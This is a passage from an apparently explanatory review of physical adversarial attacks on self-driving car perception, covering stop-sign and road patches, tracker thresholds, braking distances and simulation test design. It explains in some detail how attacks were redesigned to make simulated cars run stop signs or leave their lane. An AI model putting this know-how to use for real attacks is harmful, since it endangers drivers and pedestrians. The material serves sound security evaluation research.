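|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement with the photographs for AdvScene and 93.5% for the flat patch. They calculate agreement by subtracting the difference in overall success rates from 100%, so an overestimate in one row can cancel an underestimate in another. The flat patch scores 93.5% even though it predicts about 60% success in a situation where the real patch almost never worked.

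The same calculation makes AdvScene look better than it is. Averaged over all eight combinations of distance and angle, agreement is 93.7% for AdvScene and 81.0% for the flat patch. AdvScene is still clearly better overall, but beyond 3 metres it is less accurate than the flat patch and greatly overestimates how well the attack works. The researchers think this is because distant objects fill fewer pixels. They base their main conclusions on nearer views, although nearly everything that matters for driving happens beyond 3 metres.

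With only seven objects, the results in some rows may also depend on one or two of them. The steepest angles had almost no success below 1 metre but the highest success of all between 1 and 3 metres, which is hard to explain by angle alone.

They then tested patches in 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of videos of everyday objects, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's public driving data. For each scene, they made 2,457 images by varying nine camera settings across 91 values each, with three slightly different copies per value. They changed one setting at a time, so the results do not show how well a patch works when a sign is both far away and at an angle, as it often is from a car.

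Attack success was generally highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away. It fell faster, and unevenly, in the Waymo scenes. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the sign becomes more oblique only when the camera moves in one direction. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also responded differently to the same changes, so two models that look equally vulnerable in one image may not be equally vulnerable along a road.

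The study tests common components of earlier attacks, not the published patches. Only expectation over transformation (EOT) greatly widened the range of conditions in which patches worked. Penalties for unprintable colours, abrupt pixel changes and large L2 distances had little effect on that range, which suggests that an attacker could make a patch more printable or fainter without narrowing it much. Larger patches worked better but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

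Yuan and Zhang also moved a patch designed for an object in one scene to the same kind of object in another, for example from one book to a different book. The attack then worked hardly more often than with no patch. This counts against using one design in many places, but they had optimised each patch from a single photograph to produce one particular wrong label. A patch designed on thousands of images, or one that only has to hide an object, might carry over better.

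### Conditions and distances outside the tests

None of these experiments with printed objects covers rain, snow or a road at night, and AdvScene leaves out changes in lighting, weather and motion blur. These results therefore don't establish whether an attack would work in such conditions. Wet asphalt is darker and reflects the sky, which could hide a patch's pattern, but bad weather also makes ordinary signs harder to detect. A benign control is therefore even more necessary in bad weather than in good weather.

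Averages can also hide how failures are distributed. The cone's 96% could mean that the attack always works in 96 scenarios and never in four, or that it fails at one position in 25 in every scenario. In the first case, most cars would never detect the cone. In the second, every car would probably detect it briefly, and the tracker might then keep tracking it. Publishing the results for each scenario would show which is true.

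Some tests use distances that have little to do with driving. Wang and colleagues placed their posters 7 to 10 metres ahead, arguing that a false vehicle so close would leave a driver little time to react. But they expect driving software to ignore an object that appears in only one or two frames. At 50 km/h, a car crosses the 3 metres between those distances in about 0.2 seconds, or about four frames at 20 frames a second, which is only two or three more than the software is expected to ignore.

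Yan and colleagues say their pedestrian patch threatens both surveillance and autonomous driving. They printed it at 24 by 24 centimetres and tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the person facing the camera or turned 30° to either side, 20 times in each position. It worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, and they conclude from this that it is robust to distance. That conclusion may be reasonable for a camera in a corridor, but a car's forward camera usually sits behind the windscreen, more than a metre back from the front bumper, so a pedestrian 1.5 metres from the lens is almost touching the car. To look as large from 15 metres as it does from 1.5, the patch would have to be 2.4 metres wide.

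## When a perception error becomes a driving error

A patch that hides a stop sign in 70% of camera frames may never make a car run the sign. The car's response depends on where the errors occur along the approach, how long they last without a break and how fast the car is going. Braking distance, tracking and steering limits each keep some errors from affecting the driving.

### Braking distance

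A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* stops within the distance

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*).

A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h, or 13.4 metres a second) and braking hard at 6 m/s² stops in 15 metres. If the detector misses a stop sign from 45 metres down to 20 and then finds it, the car can still stop at the line. Misses nearer than 15 metres also make no difference, because by then the car is either already braking for the sign or too close to stop in time. The attacker therefore needs the software to have no record of the sign when the car is 15 metres away.

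| Speed | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 18.4 m |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 26.4 m |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 36.0 m |

To brake in time, a vehicle that travels faster or brakes more gently must detect the sign from further away, where the sign looks smaller and is harder to detect even without an attack.

The rule about near misses has two limits. First, it assumes that the software will keep braking once it has decided to stop. Stopping from 30 mph takes 2.2 seconds, and if the software discards the sign after a fraction of a second without a detection, the planner might release the brakes halfway. Second, the rule treats the outcome as all or nothing, which suits a stop line but not a pedestrian. A car that needs 15 metres to stop but starts braking 7.5 metres away still hits the person, but at 21 mph rather than the 30 mph it would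 have hit them at without braking.

### Tracking

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that a typical tracker registers a new object only after the detector has found it in *H* frames in a row, and drops a registered object only after *R* frames in a row without a match. Earlier research recommended 0.2 seconds for *H* and 2 seconds for *R*, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. Some driving systems drop objects much sooner. Wang, Luo and colleagues list *H* = 4 and *R* = 6 for Baidu Apollo, and *H* = 3 and *R* = 5 for Autoware.AI.

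Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a sign in each frame with probability 0.9, independently of the other frames. The probability that it misses the sign in 6 given consecutive frames is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, and for 40 frames it is 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015. A car travelling at 30 mph with a camera that takes 20 frames a second records about 45 frames between 45 and 15 metres from the sign. Those frames are practically certain to include 6 consecutive misses, but there is only about a 2% chance that they include 40. The attack would therefore almost always defeat a tracker that loses the sign after 6 consecutive misses, but almost never one that loses it only after 40.

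A tracker with a short memory also has trouble recovering the sign. With *H* = 4, it needs four detections in a row to register the sign again, and at this miss rate the chance of getting them in any given four frames is 1 in 10,000. The rule is meant to filter out phantom objects, but here it also discards the few correct detections.

Jia and colleagues' much-cited estimate, that an attack may succeed up to 98% of the time and still not affect tracking, comes from the 60-frame setting. One detection in 60 frames is enough to keep the object, and 59/60 is 98.3%. The longest run of missed detections, and where it falls, matter more than the average success rate, so 98% is not a threshold above which attacks start to work. If the misses were independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate would hide the object throughout a given run of 60 frames only 36% of the time. An attack that hid a sign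 for two unbroken seconds and failed in all the remaining frames would defeat the tracker with a much lower average.

Trackers can also prolong an error. Jia and colleagues designed a digital patch that erases the box around a car and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the same car, estimates that the car is moving sideways, and keeps predicting this false course after the patch has stopped working. In 20 video clips, fooling the detector YOLOv3 for three frames in a row nearly always separated the car from its track. Erasing the box alone succeeded in at most 25% of cases until the attack had lasted *R* frames.

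A parked car that seems to pull out can stay in the tracker for two seconds, long enough to trigger an emergency stop. A car ahead that seems to move away, however, is missing for only about 0.2 seconds after the detector recovers, and a car travelling at 30 mph covers less than 3 metres in that time. Jia and colleagues used recorded video, so they did not observe how either error affected a car's braking.

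Some commercial cars seem to have a longer memory for signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues inferred from their road tests that sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign until the car has passed it, however long that takes, whereas ordinary tracking typically forgets within 3 seconds. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could register it. To fake one, it has to succeed only once. If there are *n* such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently, then

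- a hiding attack works with probability *pⁿ*
- a faking attack works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, hiding works about 11% of the time and faking almost always works. When Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored published attacks with their own, more detailed formulas, some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew everything about the model. Under the same formulas, a design feature that had seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by about one.

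### Limits on steering

Lane centering has a different safeguard. OpenPilot detects lane lines 20 times a second and adjusts the steering 100 times a second, by at most 0.25° each time. An attack on one camera frame can therefore turn the steering by no more than 1.25°, even if the software commands 90°. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph this moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives.

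This makes an isolated error harmless, but errors in the same direction add up much faster than one would expect from the figure. If the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate, the car's heading changes roughly with the square of the elapsed time, and its sideways position changes with the cube. Twenty fooled frames in a row can therefore move the car sideways about 20³, or 8,000, times as far as one frame can, a distance measured in metres. This is how the road patch could bring cars to the edge of the lane in about 0.9 seconds despite the limit.

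### Five attacks on stop signs

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks overcome these safeguards. They chose the most effective published attack for each of four object detectors, plus a second for YOLOv3. The five pairings used three attacks: RP₂, SIB and FTE.

They measured detection rates from outdoor videos of the printed signs, using at least 400 frames for each of nine distance ranges between 45 and 4 metres. They then had a simulated car approach a stop sign in San Francisco and randomly deleted its detections to match the measured rates. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and a run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

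None of the attacks caused a violation. The table shows how often the detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine distance ranges. The last column averages the published detection rates for an ordinary sign in the same way.

| Attack and detector | Attacked sign missed | Ordinary sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| SIB on YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% |
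| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

Wang, Luo and colleagues stress the contrast between a success rate above 70% and a violation rate of zero, but the last column makes it much less surprising. YOLOv2 never detected an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, so most of the 71.2% reflects its limited detection range. Between 10 and 20 metres, it even detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attacks added 5 to 15 percentage points, mostly where they could not affect the outcome.

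SIB on YOLOv3 is a typical case. At 30 mph, the car must detect the sign by the time it is 15 metres away. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered it before the car reached that distance.

The safest reading is that the attacks caused no violations in the conditions where an ordinary sign reliably stopped the car. The study's first set of results gives a violation rate of zero for the ordinary sign at every speed, but a later table, which includes only combinations in which that sign caused no violations, leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The later table is more physically plausible, since a car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop and YOLOv2 detects nothing at that distance.

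### Apparent size and the critical distance range

Wang, Luo and colleagues trace the failures to two mistakes in how the attacks were designed. One concerns the sign sizes used during optimisation. Designers who used expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern over many random views, had drawn the sign's size in pixels evenly from some range. A short derivation shows that sign sizes are not evenly distributed in the images from a moving car.

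1. In a simple camera model, a sign of real width *L* at distance *D* has the width *s* = *Lf*/*D* in the image, where *f* is the focal length. Doubling the distance halves the apparent size.
2. A car that starts at distance *D*₀ and drives at constant speed *v*, with a camera taking *η* frames a second, has travelled *vF*/*η* after *F* frames. Its distance from the sign is therefore *D* = *D*₀ − *vF*/*η*.
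3. Substituting *D* = *Lf*/*s* and solving for *F* gives *F* = (*D*₀ − *Lf*/*s*) × *η*/*v*. This is the number of frames the camera takes before the sign reaches size *s*.
4. The rate at which *F* grows with *s* is d*F*/d*s* = *ηLf* / (*vs*²). The number of frames in which the sign has a given size is therefore proportional to 1/*s*².

A sign that is 30 pixels wide at 45 metres is 90 pixels wide at 15 metres and 270 at 5. If the optimiser draws sizes evenly between 30 and 270 pixels, only a quarter of its training views show the sign from beyond 15 metres. On the road, three-quarters of the frames captured between 45 and 5 metres show it from beyond that distance. Most of the optimisation therefore uses close-range views, where at 30 mph it is too late for the attack to matter.

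The other mistake is to include distances that cannot affect the outcome. The critical distance range is the part of the approach in which a perception error can still change what the car does. It extends from the braking distance out to roughly where the detector begins to detect an ordinary sign, because there is nothing to hide before that. Concentrating on this range also makes the attack easier to optimise. In a simulation with RP₂, a pattern designed for signs of 30 to 100 pixels succeeded in 70.5% of frames on average, compared with 51.9% for one designed for 30 to 416 pixels.

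Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned RP₂ and FTE to sample sizes only from the critical range, with probability proportional to 1/*s*². They printed the new signs and repeated the test. The results below compare FTE on YOLOv5 before and after the redesign.

| Distance from sign | Ordinary sign missed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15 to 20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
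| 20 to 25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25 to 30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30 to 35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |

The redesigned attack worked better at higher speeds because the car had to detect the sign from farther away, while it still looked small. At 35 mph the car had to detect the sign by about 20 metres. The attack hid it almost completely until then, and the car ran the sign in all ten runs. At 30 mph the attack had to work down to 15 metres, and it succeeded in eight runs. At 25 mph it had to work down to about 10 metres, where it had almost no effect, and the car always stopped. A version with a penalty for abrupt colour changes raised the violation rate at 25 mph to 10%.

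In the six combinations of attack, detector and speed where the ordinary sign caused no violations, changing both the distribution of sizes and the range raised the average violation rate from zero to about 70%. Changing only the distribution of sizes gave 20%, and changing only the range gave 28%, so the attack needed both. The average success rate per frame over all distances rose much less, from 55% to 73%, and gave little indication of how much the violation rate had changed.

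### How firm the result is

Each violation rate comes from ten runs. If an attack caused no violations in ten runs, its true rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Small differences between cells could therefore easily be chance, but a change from zero to ten violations is far too large to be.

The simulated misses were also independent of each other, whereas real ones cluster. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose a detector misses 12 of 20 frames and the tracker drops a sign after 6 misses in a row. The tracker is certain to drop the sign if the 12 misses are consecutive, but the chance is only about 29% if each frame has an independent 60% chance of a miss. The simulation may therefore have made the original attacks look weaker than they are. Replaying the recorded sequence of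 hits and misses from the videos could have settled this, because it would have preserved the clusters.

The choice of braking rate also affects the results. Under the original FTE attack on YOLOv5, a car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph committed violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. At 6 m/s², it committed none with either. But stopping from 35 mph at the gentler rate takes 36 metres, and YOLOv5 detected even an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres. Without results for the ordinary sign at the gentler rate, it is unclear how many of these violations the attack caused.

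The claim that earlier attacks do not affect driving also holds only for stop signs. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested a published adversarial T-shirt, which hides its wearer from pedestrian detectors, by adding it digitally to recorded video. The original design, without their improvements, made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in many runs.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
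| 25 mph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The average is 47%, and redesigning the shirt raised it to 82%. The original shirt already hid the pedestrian from YOLOv2 in 86% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so it worked in the critical range although nobody had designed it to. The collision table doesn't include results for an ordinary shirt, which is a serious gap because YOLOv2 detected stop signs only at close range.

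Other tests support the view that tracking defeats many attacks. Shen and colleagues rebuilt three stop-sign attacks and ran them in simulation at 10 to 30 mph in different weather and light. RP₂ and SIB never caused a violation. ShapeShifter caused violations only at 10 mph, although it fooled the detector in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. The car was therefore more vulnerable at low speed, the opposite of the result for the redesigned FTE sign. At 10 mph a car needs less than 2 metres to stop and records many frames at close range, so an attack that works only close up can fool the detector until the tracker drops the sign. The effect of speed on risk varies because speed determines which part of the approach an attack has to cover.

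The two stop-sign studies share several researchers, so they are not independent. A competition described in *PASS*, by Hu, Shen and colleagues, provides some outside evidence. Teams designed patches to make a truck invisible to a simulated car. One patch fooled the detector more than 60% of the time but did not defeat the tracker, and the car stopped safely. A few teams did cause collisions, so tracking makes such attacks harder but not impossible.

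All the stop-sign results apply to a car that relies on its camera. Wang, Luo and colleagues note that they assumed full knowledge of the detector and that the effect on a real driving system remains unclear.

### What counts as a driving failure

A driving error needs a measurable definition. The obvious errors are collisions and traffic violations, such as stopping past the line. Shen and colleagues add degraded mobility, for example when a car waits indefinitely for an obstacle that does not exist. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measures the share of its route that the car completes and the number of times it leaves its lane. A car can do well on one measure and badly on another. If it brakes to a halt in an empty lane, it has hit nothing, but it has not completed its route and another car may run into it.

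For lane centering, Sato and colleagues set thresholds of 0.735 metres of sideways movement on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road, to be reached within 2.5 seconds. At these distances, a car that starts in the middle of its lane touches the lane line. Each threshold equals (*L* − *C*)/2, where *L* is the lane width and *C* is the car width. Sato and colleagues used American design widths of 3.6 metres for a highway lane and 2.7 metres for a local one, and a Toyota RAV4 that is about 2.13 metres wide with its mirrors.

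These thresholds measure danger only roughly. A car whose mirror crosses the line by a few centimetres will probably come to no harm beside a wide hard shoulder, but the same movement could be fatal on a narrow road with oncoming trucks. The figures also depend on the car's width. A car 1.9 metres wide would have to move 0.85 metres to touch the line on the same highway.

The 2.5-second figure raises more serious questions. It is the lowest that Sato and colleagues found in official guidance. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds, so choosing 2.5 makes the attack harder. But the figure is an average, so many drivers must react faster. It is also the time drivers take to brake in ordinary driving, whereas here they have to take over the steering. Sato and colleagues argue that the two are comparable because a driver using lane centering is not actively steering,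 just as a driver in an ordinary car is not actively braking. That is reasonable but untested. A driver whose hands rest on the wheel might feel it turn and resist at once, while one looking at a phone might need far longer than 2.5 seconds.

The exact reaction-time threshold hardly matters for the full road patch, which succeeded in about 0.9 seconds on average, too fast for nearly any driver who waits for the car to swerve. The threshold matters more for the cheaper six-piece version, which took 1.63 seconds on average. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds would presumably prevent some of its successes. Reporting the success rate at several time limits would let readers apply their own assumption about reaction time. The limit does not apply to robotaxis, which have no driver to take over.

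### Lane-detection scores and lane keeping

A poor measure can reverse a conclusion about which software is safer. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) compared four lane-detection models in two ways. The first was the field's usual accuracy score, the share of points on a detected lane line that lie within 20 pixels of the true line. The second was a simulation of the car's path in 40 highway scenarios, with each model connected to OpenPilot's steering software. A scenario counted as a failure if the attack moved the car more than 0.735 metres in the direction the attacker intended within 2.5 seconds.

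The three attacks tested were a white-box dirty-road patch, a black-box dirty-road patch and a plain line drawn on the road. The table shows the results for the drawn line, which is the easiest to put in place.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with drawn line | Car leaves its path, no attack | Car leaves its path, drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 20% | 90% |
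| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 30% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 25% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 5% | 30% |

LaneATT had the highest accuracy under this attack but the worst driving performance. PolyLaneNet had mediocre accuracy but kept the car in its lane most often under each of the three attacks.

The score gives every point equal weight, while steering depends most on the points nearest the car. If the detected lines match the real ones for most of their length but bend just ahead of the car, the car swerves even though most points are right. If both detected lines are 25 pixels off but parallel to the real ones, every point is wrong, yet the car may still drive nearly straight.

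Sato and Chen conclude that the usual score is a misleading measure of robustness, but their figures support a narrower claim. They compared the models' accuracy under attack, which depends partly on how accurate each model was to begin with. PolyLaneNet's accuracy dropped only 4 points with the drawn line, while LaneATT's dropped 16. PolyLaneNet also lost the fewest points to the white-box patch. The drop in accuracy would therefore have pointed to the right model in these two cases, though not for the black-box patch, where SCNN lost the least.

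The driving results also have weaknesses. Without any attack, the simulated car strayed from the human driver's path in 5% to 30% of scenarios, so some of the failures under attack may have had other causes. All four models were trained on the video collection used in the accuracy test, but the driving test used a different one, so LaneATT may have done poorly there because the footage was unfamiliar. PolyLaneNet's bias towards straight lines is an advantage on a highway but might be dangerous on a winding road.

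### How many studies test the vehicle

Shen and colleagues surveyed 53 papers published from 2017 to 2021, counting a paper more than once if it attacked several components. Of the resulting 63 entries, 16 (25.4%) included a system-level evaluation, which tests what the vehicle does with the whole driving system running. For attacks on camera object detection, the most studied kind, the share was 7.4%. Hu and colleagues counted a slightly different set of 23 papers on camera attacks, including some on traffic lights, and found that 87% tested only the attacked component.

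Researchers who attack other kinds of systems run system-level tests far more often. In the surveys that Shen and colleagues used for comparison, all the attacks on drones and 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition included such a test. Cost explains part of the difference, since a research car is much more expensive than a drone or a microphone. It does not explain why so few groups used a simulator, although Shen and colleagues point out that adapting one to security tests takes considerable engineering.

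In a more recent and narrower count, Wang, Xie and colleagues listed six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used printed objects to hide or fake traffic signs. Two of them tested the attack on a commercial vehicle, each on a single model, and one of those two did not name the model.

The stop-sign result is now a standard argument for testing more of the system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites it as a main reason for running attacks on physical hardware in a closed loop.

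## Testing the whole vehicle in simulation

Most researchers who test how an attack affects a car's driving use simulation, because simulated crashes hurt no one and a simulator costs far less than a research vehicle. Shen and colleagues list eight papers that used simulation and three that used a real vehicle. The usual method is software-in-the-loop simulation, which combines the real driving software with simulated sensor data and vehicle physics.

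### How such a test is built

The researchers first define a scene by choosing the road, traffic, weather, and the car's starting position and speed. To test the road patch, Sato and colleagues built two scenes, a highway with a concrete barrier to the left of the lane and a local road with a truck coming the other way. They used LGSVL, an open-source simulator based on the Unity game engine. Cao and colleagues tested their adversarial traffic cone in the same simulator.

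Next, the researchers put the adversarial object into the scene. Sato and colleagues placed the patch as a flat image on the road surface and adjusted its colours to account for how the simulator reproduces them. The cone is solid, so Cao and colleagues imported its three-dimensional shape and gave it physical properties.

The driving software then has to receive data from the simulator and control the simulated car. LGSVL already supported Baidu Apollo but not OpenPilot, so Sato and colleagues wrote a bridge, a program that carries images one way and commands the other. With the bridge in place, the test repeats five steps 20 times per simulated second:

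1. The simulator draws what a camera at the car's current position would record.
2. The bridge passes this image to OpenPilot in place of one from its dashcam.
3. OpenPilot detects the lane lines and chooses a steering angle.
4. OpenPilot turns the steering towards that angle in five small adjustments, and the simulator applies each for a hundredth of a second.
5. The physics engine works out where the car is after these 0.05 seconds, and the simulator draws the next image from there.

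The simulator could not draw images fast enough for OpenPilot to run at its normal pace, so the researchers switched off the timer behind OpenPilot's control loop and made the software wait for each image. The calculations stay correct, but the test cannot reveal mistakes caused by late or missing data. In the Apollo test, some sensor messages did arrive late or get lost, and the car's path differed slightly from run to run.

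A whole-vehicle simulation may also include only part of the driving software. In Sato and colleagues' simulation, OpenPilot only steered the car, while a simple separate controller held its speed. The simulated car had no automatic emergency braking, so nothing could slow it down before a crash.

The researchers also need a benign control and enough runs to average out chance differences. Finally, they have to define failure. Sato and colleagues counted runs in which the car hit the barrier or the truck. Cao and colleagues counted collisions with the cone, arguing that an attacker could make the cone far heavier than a normal one.

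### Rendering the object or injecting its effect

Both teams rendered their objects, meaning the simulator drew them and the perception software had to interpret the result. The alternative is injection, which Wang, Luo and colleagues used for their stop signs. They deleted the simulated car's detections to match miss rates measured outdoors.

Shen and colleagues used both methods in a study of three stop-sign attacks. They rendered ShapeShifter and RP₂, but could not reproduce the third, SIB, at its published strength. For SIB, they instead injected the published miss rates, which range from 32% to 94% at distances between 5 and 25 metres.

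Injected miss rates have the advantage that they come from a real printed sign, filmed in daylight with a real camera, but they describe only the conditions during filming. Shen and colleagues could not vary the weather or light for SIB, because they had already fixed the miss rate and simulated rain would not change it. Injected rates also suit the road patch poorly, because every steering error changes the camera's next image.

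A rendered object's appearance changes with rain, shadows and the car's movements, and the detector's errors cluster in time as they would in continuous video. But the results depend on how closely the graphics resemble a real camera image. Researchers can partly check this by first repeating the original detector test in the simulator. Shen and colleagues' rendered ShapeShifter sign succeeded at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, compared with 11 in the original paper. Their RP₂ sign succeeded in 66.4% of frames, compared with a published 63.5%.

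### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the driving software receives recorded sensor data and produces a plan, which the researchers compare with what an expert driver did. The recording then continues regardless of the plan. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the plan, and the next image shows the consequences.

An open-loop test can hide errors that build up. Suppose an attack makes the software steer the car 10 centimetres further left every half second. In an open-loop test, each new frame shows the car back in the middle of the lane, so the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, if nothing corrects the drift, the car is 80 centimetres off after four seconds, which is enough to cross the lane line on a highway.

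An open-loop test can also exaggerate an attack's effect. If the attack works in just one frame and the planned path veers 2 metres to the left, the test records a large error for that frame. A car that follows this path for a twentieth of a second and then plans correctly again hardly moves sideways.

Sahu and colleagues describe two earlier studies of whole driving models that used open-loop tests. One counted an attack as successful if the predicted steering angle changed by more than a set amount, without checking whether the car would then break a traffic rule. The other measured how far the planned path was from the expert's and reported a collision rate. In a test on recordings, no car collides with anything, even in simulation, so this rate can only count planned paths that would have hit something.

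The 80 recorded scenarios that Sato and colleagues used to test the road patch fall between the two types. The researchers started from real footage but reshaped each frame to match where the attacked car would have been by then. This closed the loop for steering, but other traffic in the footage could not react to the car.

### The cone and the patch

Cao and colleagues tested the cone on Apollo 5.0, the newest version that LGSVL supported at the time. They had designed the cone for version 5.5, which has the same camera and LiDAR models. The car drove along a single-lane road at 30 km/h towards a cone in the middle of the lane. It hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and stopped in time in all 100 runs with an ordinary cone.

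In the logs, the camera and LiDAR models both missed the adversarial cone in every frame, before the software combined their results. This rules out a bad decision made after the car had detected the cone. A tracker could not have helped either, because it never received a detection to carry forward.

The simulated cone had the shape the optimiser designed, without printing errors, dirt or wear, and the test covered only one cone position on one straight approach. The test shows that missing the cone leads to a crash, which the earlier detector tests had not shown. It adds little evidence about how reliably a real cone would go undetected.

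Sato and colleagues varied the car's approach to the patch much more. On each road, they used 18 starting positions, nine across the lane at each of two distances from the patch, 50 and 100 metres. They ran OpenPilot 0.6.6 with the steering characteristics of a Toyota RAV4, and the attack succeeded in all ten runs from every position.

| | Highway | Local road |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 2.7 m |
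| Speed | 65 mph (105 km/h) | 45 mph (72 km/h) |
| What the car hit | Concrete barrier | Oncoming truck |
| Average time to success | 0.97 s | 1.36 s |
| Average greatest sideways movement | 0.76 m | 0.55 m |

Without the patch, the car's greatest sideways movement averaged at most 1.8 centimetres. Both success times are well below the 2.5 seconds the researchers allow for a driver to react.

The car's starting position varied across the 18 approaches, but OpenPilot steered it back towards the middle of the lane before the patch pulled it to the left. Many of the approaches were therefore similar by the time the attack began.

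The simulated patch was also very large. It measured 5.4 by 70 metres, or 378 square metres, and was twice as wide as a lane on the local road. Covering that area would take about 29 of the pieces that the researchers thought two people could handle, whereas the cheaper version in their deployment study used eight. They did not simulate the eight-piece version, so the 100% result applies to a patch that an attacker would find much harder to lay. As in the miniature test, the control was a road without a patch.

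### What a perfect score means

No number of successful runs can prove that an attack always works. The calculation behind the upper bound for Shrestha and colleagues' decals also works in reverse. If all *n* independent runs succeed, the 95% lower bound on the true success rate is

*q* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any lower success rate would produce a perfect score less than one time in 20.

| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the true success rate |
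|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 18 | 85% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 180 | 98% |
| 300 | 99% |

The cone's 100 collisions in 100 runs support a true collision rate above about 97%, while the 100 runs without a collision for an ordinary cone support a rate below about 3%. Chance cannot explain a difference this large. For the patch, ten successes from one starting position support a success rate above about 74% from that position.

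The lower bound on the success rate for a whole road depends on the number of runs. Eighteen positions with ten runs each make 180 runs per road, but Sato and colleagues' results table lists 100 successes in 100 runs for each road. The discrepancy matters little here, because the bound is about 97% with 100 runs and 98% with 180.

Whether the runs were independent matters much more. In the runs without a patch, the standard deviation of the car's greatest sideways movement was less than a millimetre, and ten nearly identical runs provide little more information than one. If each starting position counts as a single trial, the bound for a road falls to 85%, and it falls further if the approaches had converged before the patch took effect.

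The bounds also apply only to the road, speed and software version tested. To generalize to other roads, researchers have to count each road as a single trial. Two successes on two roads give a lower bound of 22%, and even that assumes the researchers picked the roads at random. One run on each of 100 roads would therefore be far more informative than 100 runs on the same road, although building the scenes would take much longer.

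Researchers need more runs when an attack works only some of the time. In the closed-loop test of the flower-patterned T-shirts, the car stopped in five of ten runs, which is compatible with a true stopping rate from 19% to 81%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 50% from one of 30%, researchers would need about 93 runs for each pattern.

### Forty-five combinations of speed, light and weather

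The cone and patch simulations each used a software setup that the team had put together for its own purposes, so the results are hard to compare with anyone else's. Shen and colleagues built PASS, a shared platform, to solve this problem. Researchers can use it to load an attack, replace individual parts of the driving software, and calculate detector errors and driving errors from the same runs. Hu and colleagues report that an early version covered 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios.

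The 45 stop-sign scenarios combine five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three times of day (sunrise, noon and sunset) and three kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy and rainy). Shen and colleagues ran each configuration ten times. The results below are for sunny weather at noon and one version of the driving software. The fourth column gives the highest share of missed frames in any 50 consecutive frames.

| Attack | Speed | Frames missed within 20 m | Worst 50 frames | Runs past the stop line |
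|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | 10 mph | 78.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ShapeShifter | 30 mph | 88.7% | 98.0% | 0% |
| RP₂ | 10 mph | 51.8% | 100% | 0% |
| RP₂ | 30 mph | 49.8% | 59.6% | 0% |
| SIB | 10 mph | 57.4% | 100% | 0% |
| SIB | 30 mph | 74.1% | 100% | 0% |

ShapeShifter's success rate within 20 metres was lowest at 10 mph, the only speed at which it caused violations.

SIB introduced the measure based on 50 consecutive frames to show whether errors last long enough to matter, but it is no better at predicting violations. All three attacks scored 100% at 10 mph, and only ShapeShifter caused violations.

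Shen and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the tracker, but this explanation seems incomplete. Their tracker drops a sign after 40 missed frames in a row, so 50 misses should have been enough to make it drop the sign in all three cases. Perhaps the misses came before the tracker had registered the sign, or when the car had almost stopped. Reporting where the longest run of misses began would have settled this.

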